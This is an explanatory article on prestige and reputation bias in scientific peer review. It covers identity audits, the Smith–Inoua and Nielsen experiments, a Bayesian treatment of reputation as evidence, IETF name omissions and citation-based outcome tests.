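# Prestige, novelty and conformity biases in peer review

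## How peer review works and how bias in it is measured

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it or a funder pays for it. Journals call these researchers referees or reviewers and choose them for their knowledge of the author's field. Their reports can improve a study and keep out substandard work. Peer review also rations limited grant money and space in prominent journals, which the US Office of Research Integrity counts among the system's purposes. The National Cancer Institute began to require peer review of funding proposals in 1937, and all major US federal agencies now use it.

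According to *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, editorial committees in the eighteenth century read and selected manuscripts themselves, and journals turned to outside experts only in the twentieth century, as science grew and split into more specialties than one board could cover. A single review decision can matter a great deal, because one paper in a prestigious venue or one early grant may affect a whole career, as *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, a study of citation bias, points out.

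### From submission to decision

When a researcher submits a manuscript to a selective journal, an editor reads it first and may reject it without sending it to outside reviewers (a desk rejection). Otherwise, the editor recruits a few experts, who each write a report and recommend that the journal accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. The editor weighs these recommendations, sometimes against each other, but is not bound by them when making the decision.

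Under single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. Under double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. (Some journals use the terms single-anonymous and double-anonymous.) Double-blind review hides the authors' names from the reviewers, but normally not from the editor. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, by the economist Kevin Boudreau (2026), describes an experiment with double-blind review at the *American Economic Review*, which removed names and affiliations just before sending papers to referees. So under either system, someone who knows who the authors are usually makes the desk rejection and the final decision.

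Conferences, which matter as much as journals in computer science, review papers in a similar way. The organisers assign each submission to a few reviewers, usually at least three, who make independent recommendations. The organisers then make the decision (*Context-Aware Reviewer Assignment for Trust Enhanced Peer Review*). Some conferences have tried a compromise between the two kinds of blinding. At ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, reviewers saw the authors' names only after submitting an initial review. *The role of author identities in peer review* used this arrangement to check whether reviewers changed their verdicts after seeing the names.

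Grant reviewers see the applicant's name throughout, because funders generally ask them to assess the people as well as the plan. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a few assigned reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. Each score has an adjective attached, but reviewers decide for themselves what separates an "exceptional" application from an "outstanding" one. The panel then meets to hear the assigned reviewers' views, discuss the application and give final scores, on which agency officials base the funding decision. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites work in which panel discussion changed the funding decision for only around 10 per cent of applications, compared with the decisions that reviewers' scores before the meeting would have produced.

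### Bias and disagreement

Calling a review biased implies that it departs from some ideal, but Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) observe in *Bias in peer review* that researchers tend to leave that ideal implicit. The natural candidate is impartiality. Lee and Schunn (2011), drawing on the philosopher Hugh Lacey, describe it as a condition in which any observer would recognise the same evidence and interpret its bearing on a theory in the same way. On this view, a review is biased if the verdict on the same work would change with something that should make no difference, such as the author's fame or the reviewer's sympathies.

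Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified. A disparity is broader, covering any direct or indirect causal effect with a bias somewhere along its path. Suppose that a famous university gives its staff better instruments, that the instruments lead to better papers, and that reviewers accept more of those papers because they are better. The reviewers have shown no prestige bias. If the distribution of instruments was itself unjustified, there is still a prestige disparity in publication, but retraining reviewers would not address its cause. Data can show that an author's name changes the verdict, but Traag and Waltman stress that whether this is wrong is an ethical question that data cannot settle.

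Disagreement between reviewers is something else. Boudreau writes the verdict of reviewer *i* on submission *j* roughly as follows:

verdict(*i*, *j*) = g(Q*j*, A*j*, R*i*, S) + noise

Q is the submission and its quality, A the author's attributes, R the reviewer's expertise and outlook, and S the rules of the review system. The unknown function g maps these to a score. Status bias means the score changes when only A changes. Disagreement means two reviewers give the same paper different scores, because they differ in R or because of noise.

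Reviewers can disagree about a proposal even when the applicant's name stays the same. In 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon measured this disagreement using 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation had already decided, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Half had been funded. New experts scored the proposals with the applicants' names left on. According to Boudreau, the old and new average scores correlated at between 0.60 and 0.66, and the funding decision would have been reversed for 25 to 30 per cent of the proposals. Applicants who lost in one round but would have won in the other can fairly complain of bad luck, but these figures don't imply that any reviewer was biased.

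Some disagreement between reviewers may even be desirable. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee argues that low agreement scores can reflect legitimate differences over how to interpret and apply a field's criteria. A statistician and a clinician will look at different parts of the same trial, and an editor may have chosen them for that reason. Disagreement is evidence of bias only when it has a pattern, for example when reviewers from one school of thought consistently score that school's papers higher than other competent readers do.

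### Four ways to look for bias

Nobody can observe Q at the time of review, which makes all this research difficult. Reviewers do not usually rerun the experiments, and the importance of a result may take decades to become clear. Researchers have four main ways around this problem.

In an identity audit, researchers show judges identical work under different author details and compare the verdicts. In the best-known example, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles that psychology journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and sent the articles back to the same journals. The journals recognised three as duplicates and rejected eight of the nine that went through review. Because the text is the same, a properly controlled audit can show that the author details cause the difference in verdicts.

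Peters and Ceci's study lacked a control. They had planned a second arm, in which rejected manuscripts would be resubmitted under famous names, but editors detected the scheme and institutions intervened. Without that arm, we cannot tell how many of the nine papers would have been rejected anyway. The journals rejected about 80 per cent of submissions, and at that rate, eight or more of nine ordinary submissions would be rejected about 44 per cent of the time. The same journals had already accepted these papers once, so they might be expected to do better than ordinary submissions, but how much better depends on how much luck the first acceptance involved. Boudreau also points out that one of the invented affiliations, the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", does not resemble even a modest research university, so referees may have responded to its strangeness more than to its obscurity.

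Audits generally face a trade-off over whether to tell reviewers that they are taking part in a study. Reviewers who are told know that their verdicts have no consequences, and may judge more carelessly, or more virtuously, than they would a real submission. If reviewers aren't told, they believe the stakes are real, but the study deceives busy people and can end as this one did.

Experiments can avoid the deception by using real submissions and randomly assigning whether reviewers see the authors' names. Tomkins and Heavlin (2017), in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, describe a conference that gave every paper two reviewers who could see the authors and two who could not. The *American Economic Review* experiment instead put all of a manuscript's reviewers in the same condition, depending on whether its submission number was odd or even. In both designs the reviews have real consequences,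 and the quality of the papers is balanced between conditions, exactly when both kinds of reviewer read the same paper and on average when they read different ones. Such trials can therefore show whether seeing the names changes reviewers' verdicts.

A trial that compares reviews done with and without authors' names can show whether the names affect scores more easily than it can show why. Authors at famous institutions also tend to be more senior and better connected, so if their names help them, the trial can't identify which of these advantages is responsible. When reviewers guess the author from the topic or the reference list, the effect of names will usually look smaller than it is. Most importantly, if reviewers who see the names score famous authors higher, the scores alone can't show whether they are overrating those authors or using sound information about who does reliable work.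 Distinguishing the two requires an outside measure of quality.

Regressions on archived decisions are cheaper and far larger. LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues, in *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes*, for instance, fitted them to the records of submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. The researcher takes thousands of past decisions and estimates how the chance of success varies with, say, the rank of the author's institution, among papers that are alike in topic, team size and whatever else the archive holds. This covers ordinary reviewing under ordinary conditions, and it can locate the stage at which a gap opens up. But the archive does not hold quality, and a little algebra shows what follows. Suppose that the verdict depends on both prestige and quality, and that quality itself rises with prestige:

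verdict = β × prestige + λ × quality + noise

quality = δ × prestige + everything else

A regression that leaves out quality estimates β + λδ instead of β, the direct effect of prestige. If reviewers ignore prestige, so that β is zero, the regression still shows a "prestige effect" of λδ, only because authors at prestigious institutions wrote better papers. If β is positive, the estimate is off by λδ.

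Some study designs can partly separate bias from manuscript quality. *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, a study of the journal *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, compared author-suggested and editor-suggested reviewers of the same manuscript, which holds quality fixed, and also controlled for the research's later scientific impact. This design works well for studying bias among reviewers but does little for questions about authors, since each manuscript has only one set of authors. Adding more controls can also hide bias. If a researcher studying editorial decisions controls for referees' scores, the analysis removes any bias in those scores and measures only what the editor added.

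The outcome test infers bias from how papers perform after review, usually measured by citations. If a journal holds newcomers to a higher bar than established authors, the newcomers' papers it accepts should be better and should later be cited more. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, applied this logic to submissions at four leading economics journals. Among papers that referees had rated alike, those by highly published authors later received more citations. Taken at face value, this means referees were harder on prolific authors, the opposite of what most critics of peer review would predict. Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2018), in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, later made a similar comparison between papers by women and men.

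This test assumes that citations measure quality. If readers cite famous authors partly because they are famous, a famous author's paper will get more citations than an equally good paper by an unknown author. The test will then wrongly suggest that reviewers held the famous author to a higher standard, and it could even hide favouritism. To check for this, Card and DellaVigna asked specialists how many citations each paper in a matched pair ought to have relative to the other, and found no sign that prolific authors were over-cited. This is useful evidence, but specialists asked about published papers in their own field may well know who wrote them, and could share the bias the survey was meant to detect. Publication may also raise citations by itself, and Card and DellaVigna (2020) included this effect in the model in the journal version of their paper.

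Comparing average citations can mislead even when citations measure quality accurately. A journal might accept any paper it expects to receive at least ten citations, whoever wrote it. If most submissions from established authors would receive forty and most from newcomers would receive twelve, the established authors' accepted papers will average far more citations. A naive test would then wrongly suggest that the journal demanded more of established authors, when the threshold was the same for everyone. A better test compares papers near the threshold, and Card and DellaVigna came closer to this by comparing papers that referees rated alike.

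### The Matthew effect

The subject grew out of an idea that was mainly about how scientists get credit for their work. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists receive too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happened especially when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". He found the laureates' testimony fairly persuasive because they themselves gained from the pattern.

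He thought the effect could help as well as harm. Scientists cannot read everything, and a known name helps them find work that deserves attention. In one survey he cited, psychologists chose 15 to 23 per cent of the articles they read because of who wrote them. He also described a wider process of cumulative advantage, in which money and promising students go to the places that already have them. Six American universities had trained 22 per cent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of those who later won a Nobel prize.

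Near the end of the paper, Merton turns to refereeing with a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh. Rayleigh's name was missing from a manuscript, and a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found merit in the paper. Merton argued that the Matthew effect had here become an "idol of authority" and broken the norm of universalism, by which science should judge a claim without regard to who makes it. He could not say how often editors and referees behaved like that committee, because "next to nothing" was known about it.

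Four views of what reviewers do have since emerged. One is that reviewers judge the same work more favourably when a famous name or institution is attached to it. A rival view is that reputation is useful evidence, which a sensible reviewer consults because the quality of new work is hard to judge. A third is that unequal outcomes arise mostly outside the reviewers' reports, from who has the means to do the research, who submits it and what editors decide. The fourth is that reviewers favour work that agrees with what they already believe.

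## The view that reviewers reward the name on the paper

On this view, reviewers are kinder to a paper when they respect its author and harsher when they have never heard of the author, even if the text is the same. Psychologists call this kind of error a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect leads people to rate them well in others they haven't checked. Merton's anecdote about Lord Rayleigh fits the pattern but can't show how large the effect is, which identity audits can measure, at least for the papers they use.

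### Accepted papers under unknown names

Peters and Ceci audited 12 psychology journals that let referees see authors' names, using papers that had already passed review. Each article had at least one author in a prestigious psychology department, according to All About Work's *Is Peer Review Truly Unbiased?* (2013). Peters and Ceci invented new authors at institutions "without meaning or status in psychology" and slightly reworded the title, abstract and opening paragraphs so that fewer people would recognise the work, but changed nothing else.

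Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers who handled the papers spotted a resubmission. Of the 18 referees who reviewed the nine undetected papers, 16 recommended rejection, and the editors agreed with them. The referees often complained of "serious methodological flaws".

Armstrong (1982), in *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?*, asked 21 full professors, who knew the system well, to predict these results. They expected the journals to detect 66 per cent of the papers and reject 42 per cent of the rest. The journals actually detected 25 per cent and rejected 89 per cent of the rest.

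Peters and Ceci had no control group, and at the journals' usual rejection rate of 80 per cent, chance alone would produce eight or more rejections out of nine about 44 per cent of the time. But the journals had already accepted all of these papers once, so they might reject fewer of them on a second try under the real authors' names. If they rejected 70 per cent, the probability of eight or more rejections would be about 20 per cent. It would be 7 per cent at a rejection rate of 60 per cent, 2 per cent at 50 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent at the professors' figure of 42 per cent. So chance is a plausible explanation only if the first acceptance was very weak evidence of a paper's merits, which would itself be a criticism of peer review.

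Chance and bias are not the only possible explanations. Work that was new when the journals first accepted it may have looked stale two or three years later, but Armstrong notes that no referee objected that the results were old. Martin Starr, then editor-in-chief of *Management Science*, replied to Armstrong that the editors had probably chosen bad referees, because good ones would have recognised the papers or at least known that they added nothing new. Bad referees might also find faults in sound papers, so this explanation is difficult to rule out. But if the editors chose weaker referees because the authors were unknown, the names still affected the outcome.

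Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names and institutions together, so even if the author details caused the rejections, we can't tell which detail mattered. They also didn't test whether adding a famous name would help a paper without one.

### Fame and obscurity, measured separately

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided most of these problems by using a new finance paper with two real authors of very different standing. Vernon Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42 citations. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so their affiliation did not vary. Because both had written the paper, the editor could truthfully show either man as the corresponding author and leave the other out. Nobody had posted or presented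 the paper, so reviewers could not find the authors by searching for it.

The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* sent about 3,300 invitations to review the paper. The researchers randomly assigned conditions to institutions rather than individuals, so that colleagues would be less likely to talk to each other and discover the experiment. In the three groups used for the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or nobody. They had agreed to review before seeing any name, so the name could not have influenced who took part.

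These were their recommendations, in per cent:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23 | 19 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 110 | 48 | 28 | 22 | 2 |
| Inoua | 101 | 65 | 25 | 8 | 2 |

Putting Smith's name on the manuscript cut the share of reviewers recommending rejection by about 26 percentage points compared with leaving it anonymous, and putting Inoua's name on it raised the share by about 17. Both differences are statistically significant. They would matter a good deal to an author, because this journal eventually published 93 per cent of the papers it sent back for revision after a first round in 2018–2020.

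The name also changed how reviewers rated particular parts of the paper. The journal asked them six questions, including whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. Smith's version scored higher than both other versions on all six. Inoua's scored significantly lower than the anonymous version on three: the newness of the information, the support for the conclusions, and the figures and tables, which were the same for every reviewer.

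The anonymous version matters because reviewers might be stricter whenever they can't see who wrote a paper, whether or not the author is famous. In an experiment that compared only famous names with no names, this strictness would look like a prestige effect. Huber and colleagues' experiment can separate the two, since the 23 and 65 per cent figures come from two groups of reviewers who both saw a name.

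An earlier experiment in orthopaedics has this weakness. Kanu Okike and colleagues fabricated a manuscript about communication and safety during surgery, and the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* sent it to 256 reviewers. Half were to see the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, both from prominent institutions, and the other half were to see no names. *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that the journal had told potential reviewers about a study planned for the coming year and let them opt out. The reviewers did not know which manuscript it would involve.

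Reviewers returned 119 reports, 62 with the authors' names visible and 57 without. Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that reviewers who saw the names were 19 percentage points more likely to recommend acceptance. HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016) puts the ratio of the two acceptance rates at 1.28, which implies rates of roughly 87 and 68 per cent. Reviewers who saw the names also gave marks about one point out of ten higher in all eight categories, and the difference was significant in seven.

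Okike and colleagues had planted five subtle errors in the manuscript, and both groups of reviewers found fewer than one on average. This might mean that the names made reviewers more generous without making them read less carefully, but with so few errors found, a difference in care would be hard to detect. No version of the manuscript carried the names of unknown authors, so the experiment can't show that prestige, rather than the mere presence of names, produced the higher marks, or whether reviewers penalize unknown authors.

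### Who agrees to review

An author's name can affect peer review before anyone has read the paper, by making people more or less willing to review it. Huber and colleagues measured this with two further groups, whose invitations already named Smith or Inoua as the corresponding author. Among people who replied, 38.5 per cent accepted the invitation with Smith's name, 30.7 per cent accepted the one with no name, and 28.5 per cent accepted the one with Inoua's. Smith's fame made it easier to find reviewers, by a statistically significant margin. There was no clear sign that Inoua's obscurity made it harder, since the difference between Inoua's name and no name is small enough to be chance.

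This effect has nothing to do with the paper's quality, and it may be harmless, since reviewers could have been curious to read a laureate's new work. But the name in the invitation also influenced who reviewed the paper, which changed the verdicts on Inoua's version. Of the reviewers who agreed to review it knowing it was by Inoua, 52 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 65 per cent of those who learned his name only from the manuscript. Perhaps the people most inclined to dismiss an unknown author's paper had declined to review it, although the experiment did not test this.

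The penalty for the unknown author, Inoua, is much less certain when invitations name the author, as they do at many journals. In that case 52 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent for the fully anonymous version, and the difference is not significant. With about 110 reports in each group, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 points in Inoua's favour to 17 points against him, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest penalty from none. Smith's advantage did not shrink in the same way. When his name was in the invitation, 19 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 23 per cent when it first appeared on the manuscript.

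Huber and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that reviewers in ordinary single-blind review favour famous authors than that they penalise unknown ones. But journals have limited space, so an unknown author can lose out even if reviewers judge the paper just as they would if it were anonymous.

### Why the effects differ in size

The most important evidence against a large, general status bias comes from an experiment with far more participants. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health to rate one abstract each. Everyone in a field read the same text, but its supposed author worked at either a leading American university such as Harvard or Stanford, a lower-status American university,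 or a lower-status university in another country.

Participants rated the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total score between 4 and 20. The university made almost no difference to the score. Across all six fields, the 99 per cent confidence intervals ruled out any average difference larger than 0.28 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The result was similar when Nielsen and colleagues looked only at participants who could correctly say where the author worked, so it can't be explained by participants failing to notice the university.

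They also asked whether participants would open the full paper and whether they would choose the abstract for a selective conference. With these questions included, there were 36 comparisons within individual fields. Two were statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. One of the two was the opposite of a prestige bias, since political scientists were less likely to choose the abstract for a conference when it came from the higher-status American university. However, the estimates for these yes-or-no questions were less precise than those for the scores, so they don't rule out a somewhat larger effect.

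On roughly the same scale, Smith's name improved reviewers' recommendations by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with no name, and Inoua's worsened them by about 0.4. Sampling error among reviewers can't explain a gap this wide between the two experiments. But Huber and colleagues changed the person and kept the institution fixed, while Nielsen and colleagues changed the institution and used authors nobody in the field would know. Harvard employs thousands of researchers of varying ability, so its name is much weaker evidence about a particular author than decades of that author's own work. Reviewers could therefore be swayed by a laureate's name without being swayed by a university's.

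The experiments that found large effects also used an extreme contrast between authors. Very few submissions come from a Nobel laureate or from two past presidents of the field's professional academy. Most authors fall between Smith and Inoua in prominence, and neither experiment shows how much a well-regarded professor gains over a competent colleague the reviewer has heard of once or twice. The 42-point gap between Smith and Inoua should not be applied to most authors.

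The reviewers' tasks also differed. Huber and colleagues' reviewers wrote reports on a full manuscript, which the editor used in deciding whether to publish it. Nielsen and colleagues' participants rated a short abstract, knowing that nothing depended on their answers, and Nielsen and colleagues say the effects could be larger in real reviewing. Only about 7 per cent of the scientists they approached completed the survey, and those most susceptible to status may have been among those who didn't. Some participants might have guessed the purpose when they saw a name like Harvard. But Huber and colleagues' reviewers also knew they were in a study of peer review, because data-protection and ethics rules required their consent, although the consent page gave no details of the experimental design. Knowing this may have made them more careful to appear fair, but they still treated Smith and Inoua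 very differently.

An author's name probably influences reviewers more when a paper's merits are in doubt. Reviewers of the anonymous finance paper were almost evenly split between rejecting it and letting it continue, so a name could easily have changed the overall result. The paper was also mainly theoretical and proposed a different framework from standard finance. Reviewers may have been more willing to follow an unusual argument when they knew it came from Smith, who won his Nobel prize for work on laboratory experiments, including experiments on markets. If so, the effect might be much smaller for a routine empirical paper.

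Huber and colleagues collected 534 reports, enough to measure the effect of these two names fairly precisely, but all the reports concern one manuscript in one field. Okike and colleagues also used a single paper, and Nielsen and colleagues used only one abstract per field. Adding reviewers to these studies would not show how much the effect varies between papers. Researchers need many papers for that, which is one advantage of experiments on real submissions, such as the one by Tomkins and Heavlin.

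The study used only two authors, which creates another uncertainty. Huber and colleagues point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial discrimination could explain part of the gap if reviewers knew or looked up what the authors looked like. They think a halo effect is the most plausible explanation. They doubt that reviewers were doing Smith a favour, since few would have known him personally and he would never learn who they were. But they can't identify the mechanism from their data. A reviewer unsure whether the argument worked might also have reasoned that Smith, with his record, was more likely than a stranger to have got it right.

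## The view that an author's reputation is useful evidence

A reviewer who trusts a Nobel laureate's argument more than a stranger's may be reasoning well. Reading a paper gives only an uncertain impression of its quality, and an author's past work is some guide to their present work, so a reviewer who wants the most accurate verdict should use both. People who hold this view accept that names change verdicts, as Huber and colleagues found with Smith and Inoua, but deny that this makes the verdicts worse.

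Economists call the use of reputation as evidence statistical discrimination, which means judging a member of a group by the group's average when direct evidence of quality is noisy. In taste-based discrimination, the judge prefers one group and holds it to a lower standard. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, connect this distinction to Merton, who called screening by reputation "functional" if it selects better work. An identity audit can't separate the two kinds of discrimination, because both lead reviewers to score the same text differently when the author's identity changes.

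### How much weight a name deserves

Suppose that papers by some group of authors have an average quality of μ, and that individual papers vary around this average with variance σq². A reviewer reads one of them and forms an impression *s*, which equals the paper's true quality *q* plus an error. The error is zero on average and has variance σε², so a large σε² means that the work is hard to judge. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Bayes' rule makes the probability of each possible *q* proportional to

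exp(−(q − μ)² / 2σq²) × exp(−(s − q)² / 2σε²)

The first term is largest when *q* is near the group's average, and the second when *q* is near the reviewer's impression. Their product is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. The peak lies where

(q − μ) / σq² = (s − q) / σε²

and solving for *q* gives the reviewer's best estimate:

estimate = (σq² × s + σε² × μ) / (σq² + σε²)

This is a weighted average of the impression and the group's record. In an invented example, established authors' papers average 6 and lesser-known authors' papers average 5, with σq² equal to 1 in both groups. A reviewer reads one paper from each group and gets an impression of 6 from both. If σε² is 1, the impression and the record count equally, and the estimates are 6.0 for the established author and 5.5 for the lesser-known one. If σε² is 3, the record gets three-quarters of the weight, and the estimates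 are 6.0 and 5.25. The lesser-known author loses more when the work is harder to judge, even though the reviewer has nothing against them.

The weight given to reputation should therefore differ between fields. Readers of a laboratory study have to trust that the authors ran the experiment properly, including many small checks that no paper describes, and a good record is a reason to trust them. A mathematical proof is all on the page, so a competent reader who checks it learns little more from the author's name. An author's own previous papers are also better evidence than the average record of their university, which fits Nielsen and colleagues' finding that the university made almost no difference to scores.

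### Counting the same reputation several times

The formula describes one reader's estimate, but journals combine several reports. Suppose three reviewers read the lesser-known author's paper independently, each with σε² equal to 1, and each forms an impression of 6. The average of their impressions has an error variance of one-third, so the author's record should now count for less. The correct estimate is (6 + 5/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 5.75.

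If each reviewer has already allowed for the author's record, however, all three will report 5.5, and an editor who averages their reports will effectively count the reputation three times. Adding more reviewers doesn't help, since the correct estimate approaches 6 as their number grows, while the average report stays at 5.5. An editor who mistook the three reports for unadjusted impressions and allowed for the record again would get about 5.4.

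The mistake is smaller when reviewers tend to make the same errors, because their three impressions contain less information than three independent ones would. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct estimate is 5.6, and if the errors are identical, it is 5.5.

An editor could in principle undo the reviewers' adjustments. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, a short philosophy paper, makes this point about reviewers who pull their scores towards the average of all papers. The same arithmetic works for a group's average. In the example, the editor would double 5.5 and subtract 5 to recover the original 6. But the editor would need to know what average each reviewer had in mind and how heavily they weighted it. It is much easier to hide the names from the referees and let the editor take reputation into account once, which double-blind review normally allows. So even if reputation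 is good evidence, it doesn't follow that referees should see it.

### Missing names on internet standards

Simcoe and Waguespack tested the effect of names at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers and computer scientists write the internet's technical rules, or protocols. Anyone following the IETF's work received a short email announcing each new proposal. Between 2000 and 2003, overloaded staff often shortened the list of authors in these emails to "et al.", especially just before meetings. Whether a name was left out therefore depended on how busy the staff were and had little to do with the author.

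Authors who had chaired an IETF working group, a position similar to that of a journal editor, counted as high-status. Omitting a chair's name from the announcement reduced a proposal's chance of publication more than omitting an ordinary author's name. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, reports that names explain up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. This is striking because the omitted names were still on the front page of the proposal.

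This is probably because names helped readers choose what to look at. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each. When the announcement showed a chair's name, the proposal attracted more discussion on the email lists and was revised more times. Names made no difference to proposals that working groups had essentially commissioned, which received more scrutiny than usual. That fits the model, since readers who examine a proposal closely rely less on its author's reputation.

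Simcoe and Waguespack also used an outcome test, with citations as the measure of quality, to see whether readers had held chairs to a lower standard. Other IETF participants cited the chairs' proposals more often, but they might have been responding to the names again. US patents and academic articles, whose authors were less likely to care who the chairs were, cited the chairs' proposals and the others about equally. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that readers were using names as information about quality.

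Equal citations support this less than they appear to, because the test compares averages, not proposals near the threshold. If chairs' submissions were better to begin with, as the argument for using their names assumes, the averages could be equal even if chairs were held to a somewhat lower standard. The chairs' proposals also got more discussion and revision, which may have improved them, so the citations may not show how good the proposals were when readers first chose them.

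### Citations to papers by prolific economists

If reputation is useful evidence, an author's record should help predict a paper's success even after accounting for the referees' ratings. In a working paper on about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals, Card and DellaVigna found that it does. They counted each author's articles in 35 leading journals over the previous five years and, for papers with several authors, used the highest count. Among papers that referees had rated similarly, those by authors with eight or more articles received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none.

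Editors could see authors' publication records and gave them some weight, but only about a fifth of the weight needed to select the most-cited papers. Desk rejections followed the same pattern. Papers by prolific authors that editors rejected without review later received more citations, on average, than papers they sent to referees from authors with no recent publications.

Card and DellaVigna consider two explanations. Referees and editors may demand more of established economists, perhaps to keep the journals open to newcomers. Or papers by prolific authors may be over-cited, and reviewers may rightly discount those citations.

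Their survey of specialists covered 148 comparisons by 74 economists and doctoral students, and found no sign of over-citation. On average, respondents would have reduced the prolific authors' relative citations by only 2 per cent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Over-citation would have to be far greater to explain the whole gap, since cancelling an advantage of two to three times would mean cutting citations by at least half. But respondents saw the papers' actual citation counts before saying what the counts should be, which probably drew their answers towards the existing numbers. All the papers had also appeared in leading journals, so the survey provides little evidence about how readers cite famous authors' weaker work.

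Under the model, referees may not have been harsh at all. They may have ignored reputation, as a referee might think proper, and simply reported their impressions. In the invented example, two papers each leave an impression of 6, but the established author's paper has an expected quality of 6.0 and the other paper 5.5. The established author's paper should therefore do better later, even though an impartial referee gave both the same rating. On this reading, only the editors departed from the model, by making so little use of the available record.

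An author's record can be useful evidence even if reviewers use it poorly, and how well they use it matters more for deciding whether to show them names. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), a column from a network of economists, tests this. Its author compared scores that reviewers gave conference submissions with and without seeing names, then followed the submissions for five years. The blind scores predicted citations and publication as well as the non-blind ones did. Citations may partly reward fame, which should have given reviewers who saw the names an advantage. That they predicted no better counts against the view that they were getting much useful information from the names.

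Knowing the author's group adds little once a reviewer has read the paper carefully, so a benefit could still have gone unnoticed. In the invented example with σε² equal to 1 and equal numbers of papers from each group, the average squared error of the best estimate is 0.50 when the reviewer sees the author's group and about 0.56 otherwise.

### How names affect authors' effort

So far a paper's quality has been taken as given, but authors decide how hard to work partly according to how they expect reviewers to treat them. Taylor and Yildirim (2011) study this with a mathematical model in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*. An evaluator chooses in advance whether to see the applicant's ability or evaluate blind, then receives an imperfect signal of the project's quality. She can't commit to an acceptance standard before the project arrives.

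An ideal standard would both select good projects and encourage applicants to produce them. But the evaluator sees a project only after the applicant has done the work, so she has no reason to reward effort except as evidence of the project's quality. Taylor and Yildirim show that if she can see applicants' ability, her standards vary too much with it and are too strict for applicants of low ability. Blind evaluation prevents this but discards information that would help her select projects.

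The earlier numbers illustrate why this matters, although they are much simpler than Taylor and Yildirim's model. Suppose that σε² is 3 and a journal accepts any paper with an estimated quality of at least 5.75. An established author then needs an impression of 5, while a lesser-known author needs 8. If a lesser-known author improves the paper by half a point through extra work that the reviewer doesn't anticipate, the chance of acceptance rises only from about 7 to 11 per cent.

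If the reviewer can't see who the author is and each group writes half of all papers, every paper needs an impression of about 6.3. The same improvement now raises the lesser-known author's chance from about 25 to 34 per cent, and the established author's by 10 percentage points instead of 8. Blinding gives both authors a stronger reason to improve the paper, though it makes the reviewer's estimates less accurate.

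Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, extends this kind of reasoning to auditions in which the evaluator is prejudiced against one group. When the prejudice is strong enough, the evaluator herself prefers a blind audition, because it encourages high-ability applicants to work harder. These results are theoretical, and whether they matter in peer review depends on how much authors' effort responds to their chances of acceptance, which the models don't measure.

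### Wrong beliefs, past favours and careless reading

The formula gives the best estimate only if the reviewer's beliefs about each group are correct. Suppose the reviewer thinks lesser-known authors' papers average 4 when they really average 5. With an impression of 6 and σε² equal to 3, the reviewer's estimate is 4.5, when it should be 5.25. A reviewer who ignored reputation would estimate 6, which is too high by the same 0.75. Mistaken beliefs distort the estimate most when the work is hard to judge, which is also when the argument for relying on reputation is strongest.

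A defender of using reputation could reply that reviewers should check their beliefs against how papers turn out. That would help, but experienced editors can be wrong even about referees whose judgement they see regularly. Card and DellaVigna report in the published version of their study that highly published referees predicted citations no better than other referees did, yet editors gave the highly published referees' recommendations significantly more weight.

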